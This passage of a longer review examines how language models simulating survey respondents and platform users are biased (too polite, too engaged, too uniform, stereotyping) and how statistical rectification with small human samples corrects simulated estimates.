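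Hu and colleagues also compared 13 base models with their assistant versions. Assistant training raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered it on the questions that divided them most. The correlation between how divided people were and how much the training helped was −0.94, but this was calculated from averages for groups of questions, so the relationship for single questions is probably much weaker.

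The pattern doesn't show that base models understand disagreement. Suppose a base model knows nothing and always predicts an even split:

| | 95% of people say yes | 55% of people say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model predicts | 50% | 50% |
| Base model's score | −80 | 80 |
| Assistant predicts | 90% | 70% |
| Assistant's score | 80 | 40 |

The assistant does much better on the first question and worse on the second, as in SimBench, even though the base model is only guessing. The best real base model scored 15.9, so guesses near an even split could account for much of the trade-off. An earlier paper, *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), found a similar effect. Models tended to give balanced answers, so they always seemed most similar to whichever groups disagreed most among themselves. Hu and colleagues also read the base models' probabilities directly but asked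 the assistants to state percentages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

In either case, the assistants were too sure of one answer on the most divided questions. Their training still helped more than this error hurt. Hu and colleagues estimate that the assistants lost 1.7 points on average by giving narrower answers but gained 6.5 from the training's other effects, probably including a better grasp of instructions.

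SimBench gives some evidence that assistant training makes simulated people too nice. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately than if they had assumed an even split across the options. A helpful assistant might avoid endorsing the statements in these questionnaires. But the models were also bad at predicting which jokes people find funny, and niceness is a less obvious explanation for that.

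Removing safety training doesn't seem to make simulated people more accurate, which suggests that this training isn't the main problem. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared three models with versions that had their safety training removed. One became 6.1 percentage points less accurate, another 2.3 points less accurate, and the third hardly changed. The modified models were still assistants, so the comparison is little evidence of how the rest of their training affects accuracy.

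A base model can also lean positive. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose small sums, on a scale from −50 to 50. People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally strongly. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at only about −25. Most of the other assistants leaned the same way, and so did the study's one base model, which rated winning £5 at about 41 and losing it at about −32. Marks and Vollberg call the base-model result preliminary, and the models were rating their own supposed feelings rather than playing someone else. Still, some of the positivity may come from the text models learn from, before anyone trains them to be helpful.

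### Good assistants can make bad users

An assistant should be flexible and try to answer every question, while someone asking for help needs to stick to what they want and usually doesn't know the answer. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether assistants can play the person asking for help. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in role only 39% of the time and otherwise answered its own question. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker assistant, stayed in role 80% of the time.

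UserLM-8b, a model trained to write the user's side of real ChatGPT conversations, stayed in role 94% of the time. The same kind of training worked better on a base model than on an assistant model, which had more to unlearn. This is some of the most direct evidence that assistant training makes it harder for a model to simulate users.

GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three of the paper's six measures and worse on the other three, and a large and a small Llama model split the measures in the same way. These results don't support the abstract's claim that "better assistants yield worse simulators". They support the weaker claim in the paper's discussion, that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators. In tests of simulated customers by Zhou and colleagues, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

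Larger models did better on SimBench, which seems to contradict this. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.71 with users' ratings of the models as assistants. But in SimBench the model forecasts how a group will answer, while Naous and colleagues had the model behave like a member of the group. A more capable model may have learned more about people and still fall back on an assistant's habits when it plays one. Similarly, in the headline tests, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate when it predicted which headline had won than when it answered as a reader. Asking a capable model what people would do may therefore work better than having it pretend to be them.

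### People who say nothing

Suppose 1,000 people see an advert, 990 scroll past and ten leave a comment. The comments may end up in a model's training data, but the other 990 people leave no text, so a model that learns from text could easily overestimate how often people react. This might explain why simulated people are too engaged, but not why they are too polite, since many people who write are angry.

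The Kuaishou logs fit this explanation, since models predicted substantially more actions than users took. Chen and colleagues also tested removing the user's history, which shows what they usually ignore, from the prompt. Given one action that the user took and one that they didn't, Qwen3-235B picked the one the user took 67% of the time with the history and 52% without it, when guessing would give 50%. However, people who tried the same task also predicted too many actions, so missing text may not be the whole explanation.

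Naous and colleagues came closer to testing the cause. They trained UserLM-8b on data that marked where each real user had stopped writing. They scored models from 0 to 100 on whether they ended conversations where the real users had, with penalties for stopping too early or too late. UserLM-8b scored 64, while ordinary assistants scored between 1 and 15, although their prompts told them how to end a conversation. A model can therefore learn when people leave if its training data shows them leaving. Prompts may help too, since the simulated parents in the matchmaking study became less keen when the prompt said they could lose interest.

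### The most typical answer

In 2020, Americans in a Federal Reserve survey typically expected prices to rise by about 3% over the next year, but answers ranged from roughly −25% to 27%. Dalloul and Pfeifer simulated this survey in a working paper, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, which Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026) summarises. Llama 3's median answer was also about 3%, but 95% of its simulated respondents gave answers within a two-point range. Across the real surveys they used, 44 to 70% of answers were more than three points from the most common one, compared with almost none of the simulated answers from any of the five models tested.

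Simulated people can differ too little even if a model accurately represents how much real people disagree. When the model has to give one answer for a person described in little detail, the best guess is the typical answer, so thousands of these guesses will look alike. If a persona's details explain a quarter of the variance in people's answers, the best possible predictions from those details will have only a quarter of that variance.

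Other prediction methods narrow the range of answers for the same reason. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, a conventional statistical program's predictions had 72% of the variance of people's answers, while the language models' predictions had 67% to 85%. The statistical program had no assistant training, so that training can't be the only reason simulated people are too similar.

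Asking a model for the probability of each answer, instead of one answer per simulated person, avoids much of the problem. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the same personas and questions in both formats. On American attitudes, the distance between the simulated and real distributions (0 means identical) was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports a similar improvement, though the answers were then slightly too spread out.

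Dalloul and Pfeifer think another explanation for the inflation result is that the models had memorised official statistics and repeated them, even when told not to look anything up. To test this, they trained a small Llama model to forget the official figures. The share of its answers that matched the most common one fell from 92% to 24%, and the share more than three points away from it rose from zero to 43%, compared with 44% among people.

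The training also used individual survey responses, which could have taught the model how widely people differ, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. The new spread also didn't match the human pattern across groups, because the model gave college graduates the highest expectations. Forgetting did make the simulated respondents react to information more like people. Before it, they revised their expectations by the same amount whatever information they read. Afterwards, news about the central bank's target and forecasts lowered their expectations, as it had lowered people's.

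Memorised statistics can't easily explain the unrealistic distributions that Moon and colleagues found for noodle purchases, because nobody had published those data. Anesti and colleagues' inflation simulation did match the distribution of answers to a British survey fairly well, after they adjusted the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are. But random variation doesn't make simulated people differ for the reasons that real people do. In a comparison by Rillo, an economist at Yale, real people's inflation expectations differed mainly because some people consistently expected more inflation than others. Simulated people's expectations depended mostly on the date, and demographics had about a tenth of the effect that they had on real people's expectations.

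### Personas that models write

Census records don't cover people's beliefs or how they spend their weekends, so researchers often have a model invent these details. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They started with 1,000 personas per US state, built from census data and containing only age, sex, race and state. A model then either added facts such as income and occupation, followed by personality and political views, or wrote a free-form description of the person.

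In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, personas built only from census data came closest to the real result. The vote moved further left as the model wrote more of each persona, and with full descriptions the Democrats won every state. The vote also moved left in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the training data probably included those results. In questions on other subjects, personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one.

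The drift continued when one model wrote the personas and another answered as them, so it doesn't depend on a model recognising its own writing. The problem is probably that models wrote the details, rather than how many details there were. With the digital twins, long records from real people made simulations more accurate and reduced most distortions, which is evidence against the idea that longer descriptions of any kind make the answering model lean further left. When a model invents a likeable, thoughtful character for each census entry, it changes the simulated population before the survey begins. A better test would compare model-written descriptions of people with descriptions of the same length that those people wrote themselves.

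### Errors that kindness doesn't explain

Models are sometimes too harsh, so excessive kindness can't explain all their errors. GPT-4o rated products about a point lower than consumers did, and GPT-5.5 was probably too harsh on some scientific papers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that output can also be too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

Stereotyping by the models is also hard to explain as kindness. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how much of the variation in people's answers depends on which group they belong to. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but 67% in one simulation. For attitudes to gender roles, the figures were about 10% for people and 60 to 69% for the models. The more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

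A lack of variety within groups could explain part of this. Suppose liberals rate banks at 2.9 on average and conservatives at 3.1, with wide disagreement within both groups. Political views then explain very little of the variation in ratings. If every simulated liberal answers 2.9 and every simulated conservative 3.1, political views explain all of it, although the gap between the groups hasn't changed. But the simulated gaps were also two to four times too large, so a lack of variety within groups can't be the only cause.

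The polling results suggested that single answers exaggerate differences between groups and that probabilities shrink them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's two formats nearly test this, and in both, the models generally overstated how much group membership matters. The answer format therefore can't fully explain why Pew's and Verasight's findings conflict.

The pull towards a typical answer could explain why demographics matter too much here and too little in simulated inflation expectations. A model's training data probably includes a great deal about what liberals and conservatives think, so the model gives each of them the typical answer for their side. The data includes much less about how, say, a 40-year-old nurse's inflation forecast differs from a plumber's, so the model gives both the national figure.

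Exaggerated differences can be worse than excessive politeness for a company deciding which group of customers to target. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that relying on the models would have meant targeting the wrong group in about half of the American cases and most of the international ones. In the international survey, a simple table of how people with the same demographics usually answer also predicted individuals' answers better than the best language model, with 39% correct compared with 28%.

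## Correcting a simulated sample with human answers

Simulator A in the charity example was easy to correct because it added one point to every rating. Normally nobody knows a simulator's error on a new question until some people have answered it. Rectification estimates the average error from a small human sample and subtracts it from the simulated result. This can remove the bias completely, but it often reduces the number of interviews needed only slightly.

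### Subtracting the average error

Suppose the charity wants to know how its 10,000 donors would rate a new letter. It simulates all of them and gets an average of 4.0. It then asks 100 donors, chosen at random, and their real ratings average 2.9. The simulated ratings for those same 100 donors average 3.8, so the simulator was 0.9 too high for them. The rectified estimate is 4.0 − 0.9 = 3.1. The general formula is

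estimate = Σsᵢ / N + Σ(hⱼ − sⱼ) / n,

where the first sum covers all N simulated answers and the second covers the n people whose real answers h are also known.

The simulator predicted lower ratings from these 100 donors than from donors in general (3.8 against 4.0), which suggests that the sample happened to include people who are hard to please. The rectified estimate adjusts for this difference, which the charity would miss by using only the real average of 2.9.

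The method removes bias because both simulated averages include the simulator's average error. If the simulator predicts everyone's rating a point too high, the average for all donors and the average for the 100 donors are both a point too high, so the error cancels. Errors that vary between donors also cancel on average, because a random sample contains them, on average, in the same proportions as the full group of donors. This works even if the simulator is bad, as long as the 100 donors are a random sample of all donors and the charity didn't use their ratings to train the simulator.

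### How many interviews it saves

A plain average of the 100 real ratings is also unbiased, so the only possible benefit of adding the simulation is greater precision. The size of that benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts which donors will give higher ratings than others.

A poor simulator can even reduce precision. Suppose the simulated ratings vary as much as the real ones and have a correlation of 0.35 with them across donors. The differences between real and simulated ratings then have 2 − 2 × 0.35 = 1.3 times the variance of the real ratings, so the rectified estimate is less precise than the plain average. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

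estimate = h̄ + λ(S − s̄),

where h̄ is the real average in the small sample, s̄ is the simulated average for the same people and S is the simulated average for everyone. In the example, λ = 1 gives 3.1, λ = 0 gives 2.9 and λ = 0.5 gives 3.0. Hullman and colleagues note that, with λ tuned to the data, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the people alone. This holds for large samples. In small ones, a badly estimated weight can still do harm.

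With the best weight and unlimited simulated answers, chance error comes only from the part of people's answers that the simulator can't predict. That part is 1 − ρ² of the variance in those answers, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers across people. The corrected estimate is therefore as precise as one from a human sample 1/(1 − ρ²) times as large. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the equivalent rule for planning a study: the number of interviews needed falls by a share of about ρ².

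| Correlation ρ | Gain in effective sample | Interviews saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.35 | 14% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 426% | 81% |

When digital twins built from people's full records answered new questions, their answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with those people's own answers. A correlation of that size would save four interviews in a hundred. Halving the number of interviews would require a correlation of about 0.7.

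A simulator that predicts the same correct average for every donor doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed, while one that is a point too high for everyone but otherwise perfect removes the need for nearly all of them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) therefore warns against using a simulator's accuracy to decide how many people to ask each question. The correlation between its predictions and people's answers would be a better guide, but nobody knows it before the survey starts, and it may differ between groups. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) points out that when predictions are good for some people and poor for others, adding more of them can make the estimate worse.

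### One hundred people in three surveys

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested rectification on three questions. One was what Americans had eaten in the past day, from which the researchers calculated calories. The other two, from Pew's panel, were whether people live better than their parents did and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four small language models simulated the answers in four ways, and each correction used 100 real answers. The table shows averages over the three questions.

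| How the model simulated people | Error alone | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Personas based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Trained on earlier rounds of the survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Trained on other survey data | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3% |

According to the abstract, simulation alone has an error of 24 to 86%, and correction brings it below 5%. But the 24% comes from a baseline that used no language model, and only three of the four correction methods got below 5%.

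The corrected estimates get most of their accuracy from the 100 people surveyed. The best weights for the simulations were low, averaging about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to plain human averages. The remaining error is probably mostly chance error from asking only 100 people. Giving the simulations full weight made every method less precise on average, equivalent to losing about a third of the human sample or more.

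The abstract's other main figure, an effective sample up to 14% larger, is for the diet question with personas based on past answers. In the simple formula, a 14% gain means ρ² = 1 − 1/1.14 ≈ 0.12, so ρ is about 0.35. A researcher could then get the precision of 100 interviews from 88. At $20 an interview, that saves $240, but the researcher has to use some of it to pay for the simulation and for background data on everyone simulated. The saving would matter more in a survey of 10,000 people, or in one with very expensive interviews.

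Using people's political party as the predictor, with no language model, might have produced a larger gain. Party had a correlation of 0.51 with answers about the Supreme Court, which the formula implies would give a gain of about 28%, even after allowing for the survey's small sample of 643 people. The language models were also given each person's party, but no way of simulating people gained more than 2.6% on that question when averaged over the four models, and the best result from any single model was 6.5%. An ordinary statistical adjustment with the same background data is therefore worth trying before rectification.

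Better models may produce larger gains. GPT-4o mini, the only OpenAI model of the four, gained about 18% on the diet question. But the correlation also depends on how well a person's background predicts the answer. In an extra test, Krsteski and colleagues simulated how much people would want to be paid to join a risky vaccine experiment, and the gain was below 2% with every method. Using the same people's earlier answers to that question gave a gain of 584%.

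### Training the simulator or correcting it

Researchers can also use human answers to train the simulator, but they need different answers for the correction, because a trained model will look more accurate on the people it learned from than on others. With a budget of 1,000 human answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues found the lowest error when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. They advise using roughly 60 to 80% of the answers for correction.

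This advice is sensible for someone who has already decided to simulate, but the gain in effective sample size averaged only 0.3% with at most 200 answers used for training, and 1.2% with 600 or more. These gains must be relative to the number of people left for the correction, since a few hundred interviews plus such a weak simulator can't match 1,000 interviews. Simply averaging all 1,000 answers would probably have worked better than any split between training and correction. Training makes more sense if researchers will reuse the model for follow-up questions, which is when Krsteski and colleagues recommend it.

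### Why a second model adds little

Averaging the answers of several models may cost less than collecting human answers, but it removes only part of the error, because the models share much of it. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested six models that answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Averaging removes only the rest, which reduces the typical error by about a quarter (1 − √0.58 ≈ 0.24).

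Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because six models that are all ten points too high will agree perfectly. Disagreement is more useful, because it can help a researcher decide which results to check first. Zerhoudi ranked comparisons between countries by how much the models disagreed, and simulated sending the top 20% to human respondents. Among the remaining comparisons with a clear verdict, the share that were wrong by more than ten points fell from 64% to 55%, so most of them were still wrong by that much.

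Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found even more overlap in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* They define a simulator as worth 23 respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of 23 people. On 961 questions from older surveys, the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents, and all 16 together were worth 25.

Instead of using rectification, they average the simulator's prediction with the human result, counting the prediction as 23 extra people, so 100 interviews become as informative as about 123. With a correlation of 0.35, rectification would make them only as informative as 114. But the prediction counts as 23 people however many the researcher interviews, while rectification's gain grows with the sample and becomes the larger of the two at about 160 interviews. Averaging also leaves some of the simulator's bias in the estimate. If the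 simulator is 20 points off on a question, giving it 23/123 of the weight moves the estimate by almost four points, which is a serious error in a close election.

### Using real answers to related questions

When a model makes similar errors on related questions, a known error on one can help correct its answer to another. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of all voters and 70% of young voters support a policy, and a poll finds that the real total is 52%. The model was eight points too high overall, so it was probably too high for young voters as well. Adding the predicted ten-point gap between the two groups to the real total gives a corrected estimate of 62% for young voters.

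Bang and colleagues give formulas for both cases. If two models have equally large errors with correlation c, averaging the models multiplies the worth of one by 2/(1 + c). If one model's errors on two related questions have correlation c, knowing the real answer to one question multiplies the model's worth on the other by 1/(2(1 − c)). When c = 0.8, averaging in a second model increases the first model's worth by 11%, while knowing the real answer multiplies it by 2.5.

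In their tests on weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as informative about a subgroup as 27 respondents from it. The arithmetic above raised this to 116, and putting the overall result in the prompt raised it to 163. Results from other questions in the same survey also helped, but less. For the whole population, showing the model half of the survey raised the figure for the other half from 31 respondents to about 50. These methods all need a real survey to start from, and most of the polls were about politics around one US election. Bang and colleagues also found that, with a fixed budget, asking a few people every question works better than asking more people half the questions and simulating the rest.

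### Training away the excess of likes

Training on real clicks made a small model much better at picking headlines, and similar training can reduce excess likes and purchases in simulated behavior. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) used logs from Kuaishou, the video platform whose users the models had simulated as too active. They had a larger model predict what a user would do and explain the prediction in five fixed steps, including the user's recent interests and fatigue, whether the content suited them, and whether the decision was likely to be considered or random. The researchers kept only explanations whose predictions matched what the user had done, and trained small models on 9,881 of them.

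Training an eight-billion-parameter model on examples with explanations written by a larger model raised its average score from 30.8 to 41.4 out of 100 on users outside the training data. The trained model also predicted fewer positive actions. Training on the same examples without the explanations raised the score only to 31.6, so the explanations seem to matter. They may not describe how users decide, though, because for some tasks the larger model saw the real answer or a hint about it before writing its explanation. The training and test data also came from the same platform and the same three months, so we don't know whether the improvement would last or carry over to another platform.

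Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate model to correct its answers. To estimate the average answer to a question, the correction model uses the question and 50 simulated answers. Because it uses all 50 rather than just their average, it can learn, for example, that widely spread answers need a different correction from tightly bunched ones. On questions left out of training, the correction reduced the error by 44 to 59% across three datasets.

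For individuals' answers, the reductions were between 24% and 71%, but most of the improvement didn't need a language model. A version that received only the question and the person's profile achieved 76%, 86% and 98% of the improvement on the three datasets. The test also split person-question pairs at random, so the correction model had probably seen other people's answers to the same questions. The test is therefore better evidence that the method can fill gaps in an existing survey than that it can simulate a new one.

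### Deciding whether to simulate at all

A researcher can reject some simulators before paying for a human sample. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks and tests them on nine models, which rated how harmful various claims were to particular groups.

The first check is logical consistency. If simulated men rate a claim 2 out of 6 on average and simulated women rate it 4, the simulated average person can't rate it 5. A stricter version requires the same mix of men and women to explain the average on every claim. If the average person rates this claim 3, the mix must be half men and half women. If men then rate the next claim 1, women rate it 5 and the average person rates it 2, the mix would have to be three-quarters men, so the answers fail the stricter check.

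The second check compares the simulation with what people familiar with the topic would expect, or with a small human survey. For example, men and women should agree that "A circle is round" is harmless but differ on some claims about abortion.

No model passed every check. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, only 12 passed the first check when it required consistency on 80% of claims. Older GPT-3.5 models tended to exaggerate differences between men and women on uncontroversial topics, while newer models, including GPT-5 mini, understated them on divisive ones. Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims fixed the understatement on divisive topics but worsened the exaggeration on uncontroversial ones.

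The consistency check may be too strict for models that simulate little difference between men and women. If all three simulated groups have the same true average, random variation will put the "average person" in the middle only about a third of the time. Failing the check also matters less to a researcher who never simulates an average person and instead combines the groups using census weights. The comparison with expectations seems more useful because it directly tests the differences many users want to know about.

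Passing both checks would only justify further testing. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the user eventually chooses whether to trust the simulation, correct it or abandon it, depending on the human evidence for the particular result they need.

### Where correction fails

Rectification needs human answers to the question being simulated. A company that has measured its simulator's error on toothpaste can't assume the same error for a new kind of phone. Zerhoudi estimated the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five others. This reduced the typical error from 19.4 points to 12.9, but corrections taken from unrelated questions raised it to 24.6. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that a correction calculated for one outcome isn't guaranteed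 to work for others.

A correction also moves the estimate towards the population the human sample represents. If the charity asks last year's donors, or only those who volunteer, it will get an unbiased estimate for the wrong people. Correcting the synthetic Senate forecasts with real state polls would have had this problem, because those polls leaned 3.8 points too Republican.

A simulator's error can also differ between groups. Suppose it overstates support for a policy by ten points among men and by two among women, in a population with equal numbers of each. Subtracting the average error of six points corrects the total, but the estimate for men is still four points too high, and the estimate for women is now four points too low, double its original error. If the human sample contains no women, the researcher will subtract ten points from everyone, and the total will be four points too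 low. In the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everybody, and the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

A separate correction for each group would solve this, but each correction needs enough people from that group. If 100 interviews give adequate precision for one group, five equally varied groups need about 500. Correcting the average also leaves the individual simulated answers unchanged, so errors about individuals remain. In the diet survey, even the best method missed a typical person's intake by 815 calories, when the average intake was 1,766.
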